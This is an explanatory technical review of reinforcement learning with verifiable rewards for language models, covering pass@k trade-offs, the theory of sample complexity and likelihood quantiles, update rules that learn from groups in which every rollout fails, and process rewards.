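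The fall in pass@k is a real finding, though, and it can occur alongside a large rise in pass@1. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0005. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

The training objective does not require such a loss. Wu and colleagues consider an ideal update that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty separately on each problem. This update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least 1, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. Real training differs because it estimates each update from a few samples, and updates for one problem affect others. The interference that Nguyen and colleagues measured may therefore contribute to the loss.

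Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for these comparisons, since a model with thousands of attempts can hit the right AIME answer by accident. This favors the starting model, whose answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's training cut the entropy of the model's final answers on five mathematics benchmarks from 1.30 to 0.66. They cite Wen and colleagues, who count an answer as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. RLVR looks better by that measure.

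Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest AIME problems, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The starting model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing is very hard because a program must pass every unit test.

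### A recent case where the gap stayed open

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, found a much clearer expansion on a task where the starting model was weak. Their models read a programming problem and write a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The specification must define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The starting model was Qwen3.8-27B after supervised fine-tuning on 19,492 examples, and the test used 300 problems that were not in either stage of training.

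| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| Pass@256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Problems that only this model solved in 256 attempts | 1 | 33 |

The trained model reached 88.2% with 8 attempts, more than the starting model reached with 256. The starting model was still improving, by 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points at its last three doublings of $k$. If its gains keep shrinking at about that pace, it will level off between 90% and 93%. This rough extrapolation suggests that a few more doublings would not close the gap.

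However, the reward had six stages and gave partial credit, so a failed answer earned between 0 and 0.4 depending on the first stage it failed, such as compiling or passing the tests. The model also practiced repairing its own failed answers. In 37% of the groups for writing specifications, no rollout passed every stage, so a right-or-wrong reward would have given no signal. Rollouts still earned different staged rewards in 88% of those groups. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but not that outcome rewards alone would have done so.

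Language models also judged part of each answer, both in training and in the test, so some of the 33 new solutions may be wrong. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. Pass@4 also rose from 77.2% to 90.5% on Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with expert-written ones, so the improvement does not depend on those judges.

Wang and colleagues also tried a much weaker model with 4 billion parameters. None of its 1,200 sampled specifications even compiled. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples raised its pass@1 to 1.2%, and 120 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.0%. Reinforcement learning could build on a small share of successes, but the first successes came from supervised fine-tuning.

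### A theory of the starting model's role

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how the amount of training needed depends on the starting model. They study a linear autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time and has only one trainable layer. A fixed function $\phi$ turns the prompt, the tokens so far and a candidate next token into a list of numbers called features. The candidate's score is the sum of these features weighted by $w$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each answer has $N$ tokens, with $K$ choices for each, and each prompt $x$ has exactly one correct answer $y^*$.

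The main assumption is a margin condition. Some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 must give the correct next token a higher score than every wrong token $v$, by at least $\gamma$, whenever all the earlier tokens are correct:

$$\langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i})\rangle \;\ge\; \langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i-1}, v)\rangle + \gamma$$

The feature vectors have length at most 1, so $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. A solution therefore exists, and the only remaining question is how many graded answers the algorithm needs to find it.

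The reward is 1 if the whole answer matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The update is a variant of REINFORCE:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t\, r_t\, \nabla \log p_{w_t}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

For each prompt, the algorithm first samples an answer from the current model. If that answer is wrong, it keeps guessing up to a fixed limit, drawing half of its guesses from the starting model and half uniformly at random. Only a correct answer updates the model, and it has the same effect as a supervised example.

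Let $\alpha$ be the starting model's probability of the correct answer, and $\varepsilon$ the error that training should reach. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of answers to mark is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is roughly how many mistakes the model must correct. The reason is easiest to see in the Perceptron, an algorithm for two-way choices. Each correction moves its weight vector at least $\gamma$ in the direction of $w^*$, but after $M$ corrections the vector's length is at most $\sqrt{M}$. The vector cannot reach further in one direction than its length, so $\gamma M \le \sqrt{M}$, and $M$ is at most $1/\gamma^2$.

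Each correction requires finding the right answer, which takes about $1/\alpha$ guesses. The $1/\varepsilon$ term arises because mistakes become rare as the model improves. A model that errs on one prompt in 100 has to try about 100 prompts to find a mistake to learn from.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 12,000 marked answers if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and about 100 million if $\alpha$ is one in a million. In the second case, nearly all of the marked answers are needed to find correct ones.

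### The likelihood quantile

A real set of prompts has many different values of $\alpha$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarize them with the likelihood quantile of the starting model $q$:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : P_x\big(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\}$$

If we sort the prompts by how likely the starting model is to answer them correctly and set aside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, the quantile is the success probability at the cutoff. To bring the average error down to about $\varepsilon$, the model only has to learn the remaining prompts, so the quantile replaces $\alpha$ in the formula.

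Suppose the starting model succeeds with probability at least 0.05 on 90% of prompts and with probability $2^{-30}$ on the other 10%. Training can reach an error of 20% with about 20 guesses per correction, because it can skip the hard 10% of prompts. Reaching an error of 5% requires solving some of those hard prompts, which takes about a billion guesses per correction. Test accuracy would improve quickly and then stall near 90%.

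In the worst case, no other algorithm can do better. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for some starting models and tasks, any method that learns from outcome rewards needs $1/(\gamma^2\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon))$ marked answers, up to logarithmic factors. If the starting model is no better than random guessing on the prompts that matter, the number is $K^N/\gamma^2$, which grows exponentially with answer length.

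Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier in general either. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labeled examples, any supervised method can end up with a quantile as low as $K^{-N}$ on some task. With many more examples, supervised training alone reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

Two earlier theoretical papers also tie success to coverage. As Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe them, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show that reinforcement learning needs a form of coverage by the starting model to explore with a feasible amount of computation. Chen and colleagues (2025) define a coverage profile, which for each threshold $\alpha$ gives the share of prompts on which the model's probability of a correct answer is below $\alpha$. The profile determines how often at least one of several samples will be correct,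 and ordinary training on example answers improves it. The likelihood quantile is the inverse of this profile and gives the threshold for each share of prompts. Neither paper analyzes policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO.

### Checking every token

The number of marks needed no longer grows exponentially with the answer's length if a checker can mark each token as soon as the model writes it. The algorithm then tries first tokens until the checker accepts one, keeps it, and moves on to the second. The worst-case number of marks falls from the order of $(K^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to $(NK + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$.

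With two choices per token and 30 tokens, guessing whole answers at random takes $2^{30}$ attempts on average, or about 1.07 billion. Guessing token by token takes two attempts per token on average, or 60 in total. The starting model then only has to give the next correct token a reasonable probability. A model that is right 99% of the time on each of 1,000 tokens gets the whole answer right only about once in 23,000 attempts, but it needs a second guess on only about 1% of tokens.

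Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on artificial data with 32 clusters of prompts and answers of 128 tokens. On four of the clusters, the starting model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, that probability was still essentially zero, while training with token-by-token rewards raised it. Although the model shared its weights across all the prompts, learning the other clusters was not enough for it to learn these four.

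The theory leaves out much of what real language models do. Only the last layer learns, so training cannot develop new features. Each prompt has one acceptable sequence of tokens, whereas a real mathematics problem has an enormous number of acceptable solutions, and $p$ is their combined probability. The theory also assumes a perfect token checker, which nobody has for open-ended reasoning. The lower bounds describe the worst tasks, not typical ones.

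Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's one test on real models is weak evidence for the barrier. They compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems and found that both had a likelihood quantile of zero on the hardest ones. But they drew only 64 answers per problem, too few to distinguish a success probability of zero from one of 1%.

### One prompt alone, and one among many

Each problem in Yue and colleagues' experiment got about 230 rollouts. For a single prompt on its own, if $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in that many rollouts would be about 0.02%.

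Training on other prompts can raise $p$ without any success on this one. Suppose a problem requires ten steps and the model gets each right 25% of the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts. On problems that need only one or two of these steps, it succeeds often enough to learn. If training on those problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, which is often enough to train on that problem directly.

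*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument with theory and experiments, and concludes that training on solvable subtasks can build complex lines of reasoning that the starting model lacked. ProRL's graph-coloring results fit the same explanation. The starting model colored graphs with 15 vertices correctly 10% of the time but almost never succeeded with 20. At a 10% success rate, more than half of all groups of eight answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make partly reliable skills work together, but they did not test this separately from the other parts of ProRL's training.

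Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish an upper limit for frontier systems. Frontier systems have since solved famous open problems, but their developers have not fully published their training methods.

How much training on other prompts helps with a hard one depends on what they have in common. Graph problems with 15 and 20 vertices require the same procedure, so training on one size should help with the other. If a problem requires an idea that isn't rewarded on any solvable problem, training on the solvable ones won't help in this way, and interference may even lower the hard problem's $p$.

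## Can a different update rule learn from groups that all fail?

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt's own rollouts until one of them is correct. Some changes to the training procedure only stop computation from being wasted on prompts whose rollouts all fail. Others use the failures to update the model, usually by making the sampled wrong answers less likely.

### Spending the rollouts elsewhere

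*DAPO* proposed dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding it to a run that already had four other improvements raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five.

Filtering out uniform groups requires extra generation, because the software can identify them only after producing them. *DAPO* reports little effect on total training time, since each step has to wait for its longest rollouts anyway and the run needed fewer steps. The discarded rollouts still use computing power, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid them by predicting each problem's difficulty before generating any answers. The filter also doesn't always help. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and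 reports average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks of 70.6% with the filter and 71.2% without it.

Dynamic sampling does little for a problem the model almost never solves. With $p = 0.001$ and 16 rollouts, about one group in 63 is mixed, and the software replaces the other 62 with groups from easier problems.

Another option is to vary the number of rollouts per problem. Zhang and colleagues' AERO, for example, draws more when every rollout in a group fails. At a success rate of $p = 0.001$, one success takes roughly 1,000 rollouts, enough for 125 groups of eight on other problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average update reaches 95% of the size it would have with a large group at 11 rollouts when $p = 0.5$ and at 69 when $p = 0.05$, and that no group size is enough when $p = 0$.

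Because the hardest problems need so many rollouts, many adaptive methods move rollouts away from them. VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), gives every problem a few rollouts and then repeatedly gives more to those whose rewards vary most. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it reached a target quality on mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts. Pilot-Commit, from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), continues only with problems whose success rate in a pilot sample falls within a set range. The range deliberately includes low success rates because such problems may soon become more informative. But with a pilot of four rollouts, a problem with $p = 0.01$ yields no successes 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues explicitly direct extra rollouts to problems the model can already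 partly solve.

### Pushing wrong answers down

The simplest way to get an update from an all-fail group is to stop comparing each reward with the group's average. Nie and colleagues use the sign advantage, $A = 2r - 1$, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the other answers in the group. In an all-fail group, every answer gets −1 and becomes less likely.

They prove that these updates raise pass@$G$. With $q = 1-p$, a group fails completely with probability $q^G$, and the average gradient of the log-probability over wrong answers is $\nabla q / q = -\nabla p / q$. Multiplying by the advantage of −1 and by the probability of an all-fail group gives

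$$q^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{q} = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big(1 - q^G\big)$$

and $1-q^G$ is pass@$G$. This sounds like a new objective, but any update that raises $p$ also raises pass@$k$ for every $k$. Over all groups, the average sign update is exactly $2\nabla p$, because a fixed baseline doesn't bias the gradient. The sign advantage therefore follows the ordinary policy gradient at twice the size.

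In their 200-step runs on GSM8K, the sign advantage beat GRPO at both group sizes.

| Rule | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Sign advantage | 73.8% | 85.8% |

With groups of four, the worst of seven sign runs reached 64.6%, while the best of seven GRPO runs reached 30.6%. In one logged sign run, the share of all-fail groups fell from 70% to 10%. A larger average update cannot fully explain the sign rule's better results, because another rule reached 45.9% with a smaller average update than GRPO at $p = 0.25$. That rule gives each answer in an all-fail group of four an advantage of only −1/4. Nie and colleagues conclude that getting some signal from every group is what matters.

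Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model scored 25.5% on a test that counted only answers given after a specific marker. In a separate test on 200 questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer, the untrained model scored 81.4%, GRPO 85.3% and the sign advantage 93.2%. So the model could already solve most of the problems, and many of its early failures may have come from missing markers or from the 256-token limit used in training. Penalizing failures would correct these faults quickly because they occur on nearly every problem.

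The results on harder problems were mixed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sign advantage scored 36.8% and GRPO scored 31.8% in a single run with groups of four. With groups of eight and three runs each, the sign advantage scored 29.3% and GRPO scored 32.3%.

### What failures teach on average

An update from failures alone contains very little information about the right answer when $p$ is tiny. If each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1, the average update over failures is

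$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ wrong}\big] = -\frac{1}{1-p}\sum_{y\text{ wrong}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of wrong answers add up to $1-p$. For small $p$, the result is almost equal to $\nabla_\theta p$, which shrinks in proportion to $p$. Penalizing failures therefore gives about as small a gradient on the plateau as rewarding successes.

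But an individual update can be large. The table shows the effect of penalizing one sampled wrong answer in the capital of Australia example, with Canberra at 5% and a step size of 0.1. The score changes are per unit of step size.

| Penalized answer | Share of failures | Sydney's score | Melbourne's score | Canberra's score | Relative change in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 74% | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 | +1.9% |
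| Melbourne | 26% | +0.70 | −0.75 | +0.05 | −2.7% |
| Average | | −0.037 | −0.013 | +0.05 | +0.7% |

Penalizing Melbourne makes Canberra less likely, because most of the probability Melbourne loses goes to Sydney. The helpful and harmful updates nearly cancel, leaving a small average gain. If Canberra starts at 0.1% instead, the same step changes $p$ by +1.2% or −3.6%, and the average is slightly negative because the step is too large for the formula to hold.

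Most of each update is therefore noise for this prompt. It may still keep the model from settling on one wrong answer, as the higher baselines did in Chung and colleagues' experiments. It can also carry over to other prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checkers that accept some wrong answers, and finds that an answer rewarded on only a few prompts can lose probability because it is penalized on all the others. A bad habit that causes failures everywhere could fade in the same way, but only if there are other prompts on which the model does better without it.

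The limit changes if the penalties differ between wrong answers. With a penalty of $w(y)$ on each one, the average update becomes

$$\bar w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} \;-\; \text{Cov}\big(w(y),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ wrong}\big)$$

where $\bar w$ is the average penalty. The covariance term does not shrink with $p$, so unequal penalties can move a stuck model a long way. But the direction depends only on what $w$ measures, such as confidence or entropy, and not on which answer is right.

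### The zero-to-one study

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied how problems first become solvable in order to find a useful way to set these penalties. They say a problem makes a zero-to-one transition when every rollout fails in one evaluation and at least one succeeds in a later one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. They then compared the failures on problems that later made the transition with the failures on problems that stayed unsolved.

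On problems the model later solved, its failed answers had higher entropy near the beginning than on problems it never solved, and the two groups converged later in the answer. To measure this, the researchers take the exponential of the entropy at each token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. They then divide its average over the first 20% of the answer by its average over the whole answer.

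The diagnosis rests partly on a small comparison. The researchers repeated the training from the same checkpoint with different random rollouts and compared two continuations, averaging over three runs. The continuation with more early uncertainty had 120 zero-to-one transitions on the training problems, and the other had 117.67. The first also had more transitions in the opposite direction, 116 against 102.67, so its net gain was about 4 problems, compared with 15 for the other. But it solved more of the 134 held-out Math-Beyond problems that the shared checkpoint had failed, 12 compared with 8.3.

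The near balance between gains and losses suggests that many transitions were luck. These counts used 64 rollouts per problem. If $p$ stays at 0.01, the model has about a 25% chance of failing all 64 in one evaluation and succeeding at least once in the next, without having learned anything. Early entropy may therefore mark problems whose $p$ was already somewhat higher. It also predicts transitions only weakly. In a test on programming problems, where the researchers measured the first half of the answer, 61% of comparisons gave a higher score to a problem about to make the transition than to one that stayed unsolved. Chance would give 50%.

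Zhu and colleagues turned the finding into a rule called Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). If a group contains a success, NAPO uses the ordinary GRPO advantages. If every rollout fails, NAPO rescales their early-entropy scores to run from 0 to 1 and negates them to get the advantages, so the rollout with the highest early entropy gets −1 and the one with the lowest gets 0.

The researchers give the largest penalties to the failures that look closest to success. They reason that a penalty barely affects a token to which the model gave a probability near 1, because the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero. Penalties have more effect where the model spread its probability over several tokens. This explains why the updates are large, but not why they should lead to the right answer.

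The table gives pass@256 after training, with the untrained Qwen model for comparison.

| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, NAPO | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B, NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |

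On Qwen, NAPO gained 10.0 percentage points over GRPO on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and two problems. Pass@1 rose from 28.3% to 29.9% on AIME 2024 and fell from 13.5% to 12.2% on AIME 2025. The researchers repeated some of the evaluations but not the training, so differences between training runs could account for part of the gain.

Giving every failure the same penalty worked badly. With a uniform advantage of −0.1 in all-fail groups, pass@256 was 17.5 points below NAPO's on AIME 2024 and 8.3 points below on AIME 2025. With −1, it was 30.0 and 23.3 points below. These gaps are larger than NAPO's lead over GRPO, so equal penalties apparently did worse than no penalty. This is consistent with equal penalties mostly adding noise, though it contrasts with the sign advantage's success on GSM8K.

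### Penalties based on confidence or entropy

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, grade failures in nearly the opposite way. They start from predicting whether an answer is correct and derive a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. In the Australian example, this penalizes Sydney more than Melbourne and so avoids most of the harmful updates. Their method, LENS, beat GRPO on MATH at every $k$ tested, with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gains were mostly on the harder problems.

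LENS then normalizes the penalized rewards as GRPO does, so the least confident wrong answers in an all-fail group get positive advantages. Normalization makes the average penalty zero, leaving only the covariance term. The method therefore moves probability from common wrong answers to rare ones. This helps when there are only a few alternatives, but a mathematics problem has an enormous number of rare wrong answers. *MGE-PO* (2026) notes that its own entropy-based rule can also reinforce a wrong answer when the whole batch fails.

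When every response in a group gets the same reward, Le and colleagues' RL-ZVP sets each token's advantage according to the model's entropy at that token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to an existing GRPO setup for two small models and found gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points on text, image and video tasks, probably because entropy does not distinguish sound steps from confused ones. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces entropy with a contrastive signal meant to estimate whether each token is correct. When models were trained only on groups with zero advantage, this method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. These groups can be all correct as well as all wrong, so the result does not show how much the model learned from failures.

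### When the only success is a lucky guess

GRPO has the opposite problem as soon as a hard group contains one success. The advantage of a correct answer is

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{\text{number of correct answers}}}$$

A lone success among 16 rollouts gets a weight of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. The larger weight is useful if the model has found a rare line of reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same weight.

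Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, estimate how common correct guesses could be. A model that solves a four-option question by reasoning 5% of the time and otherwise picks at random would be right 28.75% of the time, and about five in six of its correct answers would be guesses. Guesses can also be right on open-ended questions. In a training set of about 7,400 MATH problems, 56% had answers from a small set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100, and always answering "2" would score 2.69%.

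SignBalance gives every correct answer in a mixed group the same advantage and scales the penalties so that the group's advantages sum to zero. Its updates are smaller than GRPO's for groups with few successes and larger for groups with many. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.2% to 36.6%. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, including a rise from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the average rose by only one percentage point.

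Giving rare successes less weight also slows learning from the genuine ones. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 independent problems with realistic starting success rates. GRPO brought the hardest quarter of problems to an average success rate of 99%, compared with 88% when they removed the division by the standard deviation. Dynamic sampling was fastest but used 3.5 times as many rollouts. *Beyond Variance* (2026) pairs a hard prompt, on which it amplifies rare successes, with an easy prompt, on which rare failures serve as warnings.

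*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives rare successes even more weight. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximize $\log p$ instead of $p$, as Guu and colleagues' rescaling did. In practice, it divides by the number of successes in the group instead of the number of rollouts. With $N$ rollouts, the average update before any baseline is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

This is close to the ideal $\nabla_\theta p / p$ when $p$ is much larger than $1/N$. When $p$ is much smaller than $1/N$, it is about $N\nabla_\theta p$, so more rollouts make the update larger, but it still shrinks with $p$.

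MaxRL makes no update when every rollout fails. One version of the formula would penalize all the answers in such a group equally, but the researchers found that training worked better without this penalty. MaxRL outperformed GRPO on every model and task they tried, and was up to 20 times as efficient when sampling many answers at test time.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat a lone success. The table applies them to groups of 16, with SignBalance's adjustable scale set to 1. The last column gives the average update on a prompt with a very small $p$.

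| Rule | Lone correct answer | Each wrong answer beside it | Each answer in an all-fail group | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0 | $0.94\,\nabla p$ |
| SignBalance | +1 | −0.07 | 0 | $\nabla p$ |
| Sign advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | $2\,\nabla p$ |
| GRPO | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0 | $3.87\,\nabla p$ |
| MaxRL | +15 | −1 | 0 | $15\,\nabla p$ |

The sign advantage never produces a zero update, but on the hardest prompts it changes the model less, on average, than GRPO does.

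### How close to zero the tests came

Most of these experiments used problems with a low but positive $p$. In Nie and colleagues' sample of GSM8K questions, the untrained model had a pass@100 of 97.2%, meaning it solved nearly all of them at least once in 100 attempts. They also tried the sign advantage on a weaker 2-billion-parameter model, whose success probability they describe as near zero on most problems. Its accuracy was 17.4% both before and after training.

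Feng and colleagues counted a group as all-fail after 16 failed rollouts, which is compatible with a success probability $p$ of up to 17%. The 64 failures that Zhu and colleagues used are compatible with a $p$ of up to 4.6%. Their pass@256 results come closer to the plateau. On AIME 2024, the untrained model failed all 256 attempts on eight problems, and the NAPO model did so on six. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark meant to test whether training extends a model's abilities, NAPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model. SignBalance, MaxRL and dynamic sampling need at least one success, so they cannot learn from a prompt that never produces one.

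*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used the strictest selection, 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts. Ordinary GRPO had almost no reward signal on them, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers did not try any of the alternative update rules on these problems.

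## Do process rewards restore the signal?

Even when every rollout on a prompt is wrong, some may contain better steps than others. Process rewards score these steps, so they can produce an update when GRPO with outcome rewards alone produces none. Whether that update helps a stuck model depends on where the scores come from. Some process rewards estimate the model's chance of success, and these fall to zero with $p$. Others use outside knowledge, such as human judgments or reference documents, and can still distinguish better steps from worse ones when the model never succeeds.

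### Where the step scores come from

The most direct source is people, who read a solution and label each step as right or wrong. This is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second network on the labels and let it score new solutions. Such a network is a process reward model, or step scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one way to turn its predictions into rewards. If the scorer gives step $z_t$ a probability $q_\psi$ of being correct, given the prompt $x$ and the steps so far, the reward is

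$$r_t = \log q_\psi(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

This is 0 for a step that the scorer rates as certainly correct and negative for every other step. Scorers differ in what they predict. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined two families of scorers. Skywork's estimates the chance that the solution will succeed from the current step, and Qwen's looks for the first error.

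A Monte Carlo reward needs no step labels. The software stops a rollout at several points, lets the model finish the answer $k$ times from each point, and checks the final answers. The fraction of correct continuations from point $j$ is an estimate $\hat V_j$ of that partial answer's value, meaning its chance of leading to a correct answer. The credit for the segment between two points is the change in value:

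$$w_j = \hat V_j - \hat V_{j-1}$$

A related method measures the change in value by having a different model, called a prover, finish the partial answers in place of the policy. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* attributes this idea to Setlur and colleagues.

Finally, a checker can compare each step with evidence. Li and Ng's method checks sentences against Wikipedia passages. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that answer questions with a search engine. A second language model receives the correct answer and the whole rollout, then labels each search as good or bad. If a rollout contains $n$ good searches, each gets about $1/n$ credit, and bad searches get 0.

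These credits do not depend on the final answer, so training still makes good searches more likely when every answer in the group is wrong. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method exactly matched the reference answer on an average of 34.3% of questions across four datasets, compared with 29.6% for the best earlier method. The average does not show how much of the gain came from all-fail groups. In those groups, the method can teach the model to find the right evidence, but the model still has to reach the right answer on its own.

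### Why a success estimate needs successes

Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and one of its failed rollouts has six segments. If we sample four continuations from each of the five cuts between segments, the estimated values might look like those in the upper half of the table. The lower half shows a problem on which every continuation fails.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
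|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly solved problem: value at the end of the segment | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck problem: value at the end of the segment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the partly solved problem, the credits show that the model was making progress until it made a mistake in the fourth segment. An outcome reward would have penalized all six segments equally or, if the whole group had failed, given them no signal. On the stuck problem, every value is 0, so every change in value is 0, and the Monte Carlo reward provides no signal on the prompts where one would help GRPO most.

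The chance of success varies between partial answers, but a continuation succeeds with probability $p$ on average, the same as a fresh rollout, because writing a partial answer and then finishing it is how the model produces any rollout. Eight rollouts, with five cuts each and four continuations per cut, give 160 continuations. At $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 14.8%, the figure for 160 fresh rollouts. It is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster among continuations of the same good partial answer. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the chance is at most 0.016%.

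With evenly spaced cuts, continuations average half the length of full rollouts, so 160 of them use as many tokens as 80 rollouts and yield about twice as many successes per token. But the basic method discards each continuation after checking it, so it reinforces the partial answer that led to a success but not the steps that completed it.

Even with perfect value estimates, the average update from these credits would be $\nabla_\theta p$, the ordinary policy gradient. Crediting the segments that mattered makes the gradient estimate less noisy but does not make the gradient larger, so it still shrinks as $p$ does. A prover removes this limit because its success rate differs from the policy's. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, since one that always fails or always succeeds gives every partial answer the same value.

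Other ways of sharing credit between rollouts have the same limit. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for tasks such as household chores and web shopping. It merges the rollouts for a task into a graph of the situations the agent reached, and rewards actions that bring the agent closer to an observed success. An action in a failed rollout can earn credit if another rollout succeeded from the same situation. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 62.8% of household tasks, compared with 50.0% under GRPO. If no rollout succeeds, the graph contains no success to approach, and the researchers note that the advantages vanish.

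### Checking each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng designed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) partly to free models from the confidently wrong state in their Theorem 4.3. A small checking model compares every sentence of the reasoning with passages relevant to the question. A sentence that the passages support scores +1, one that they contradict scores −1, and a neutral one scores 0. With $N$ sentences $z_j$, the reward for a rollout is

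$$R_{\text{final}}(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual 1 or 0. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A_i$ for each rollout. FSPO then adjusts the sign for each sentence, so that supported sentences get $+|A_i|$ and contradicted ones get $-|A_i|$. Neutral sentences keep $A_i$.

Li and Ng trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,523 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The table shows the models' scores in percent before and after training. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure the share of answers that a judge model labels truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to choose which of two answers is factually correct.

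| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 6.7 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 13.3 |
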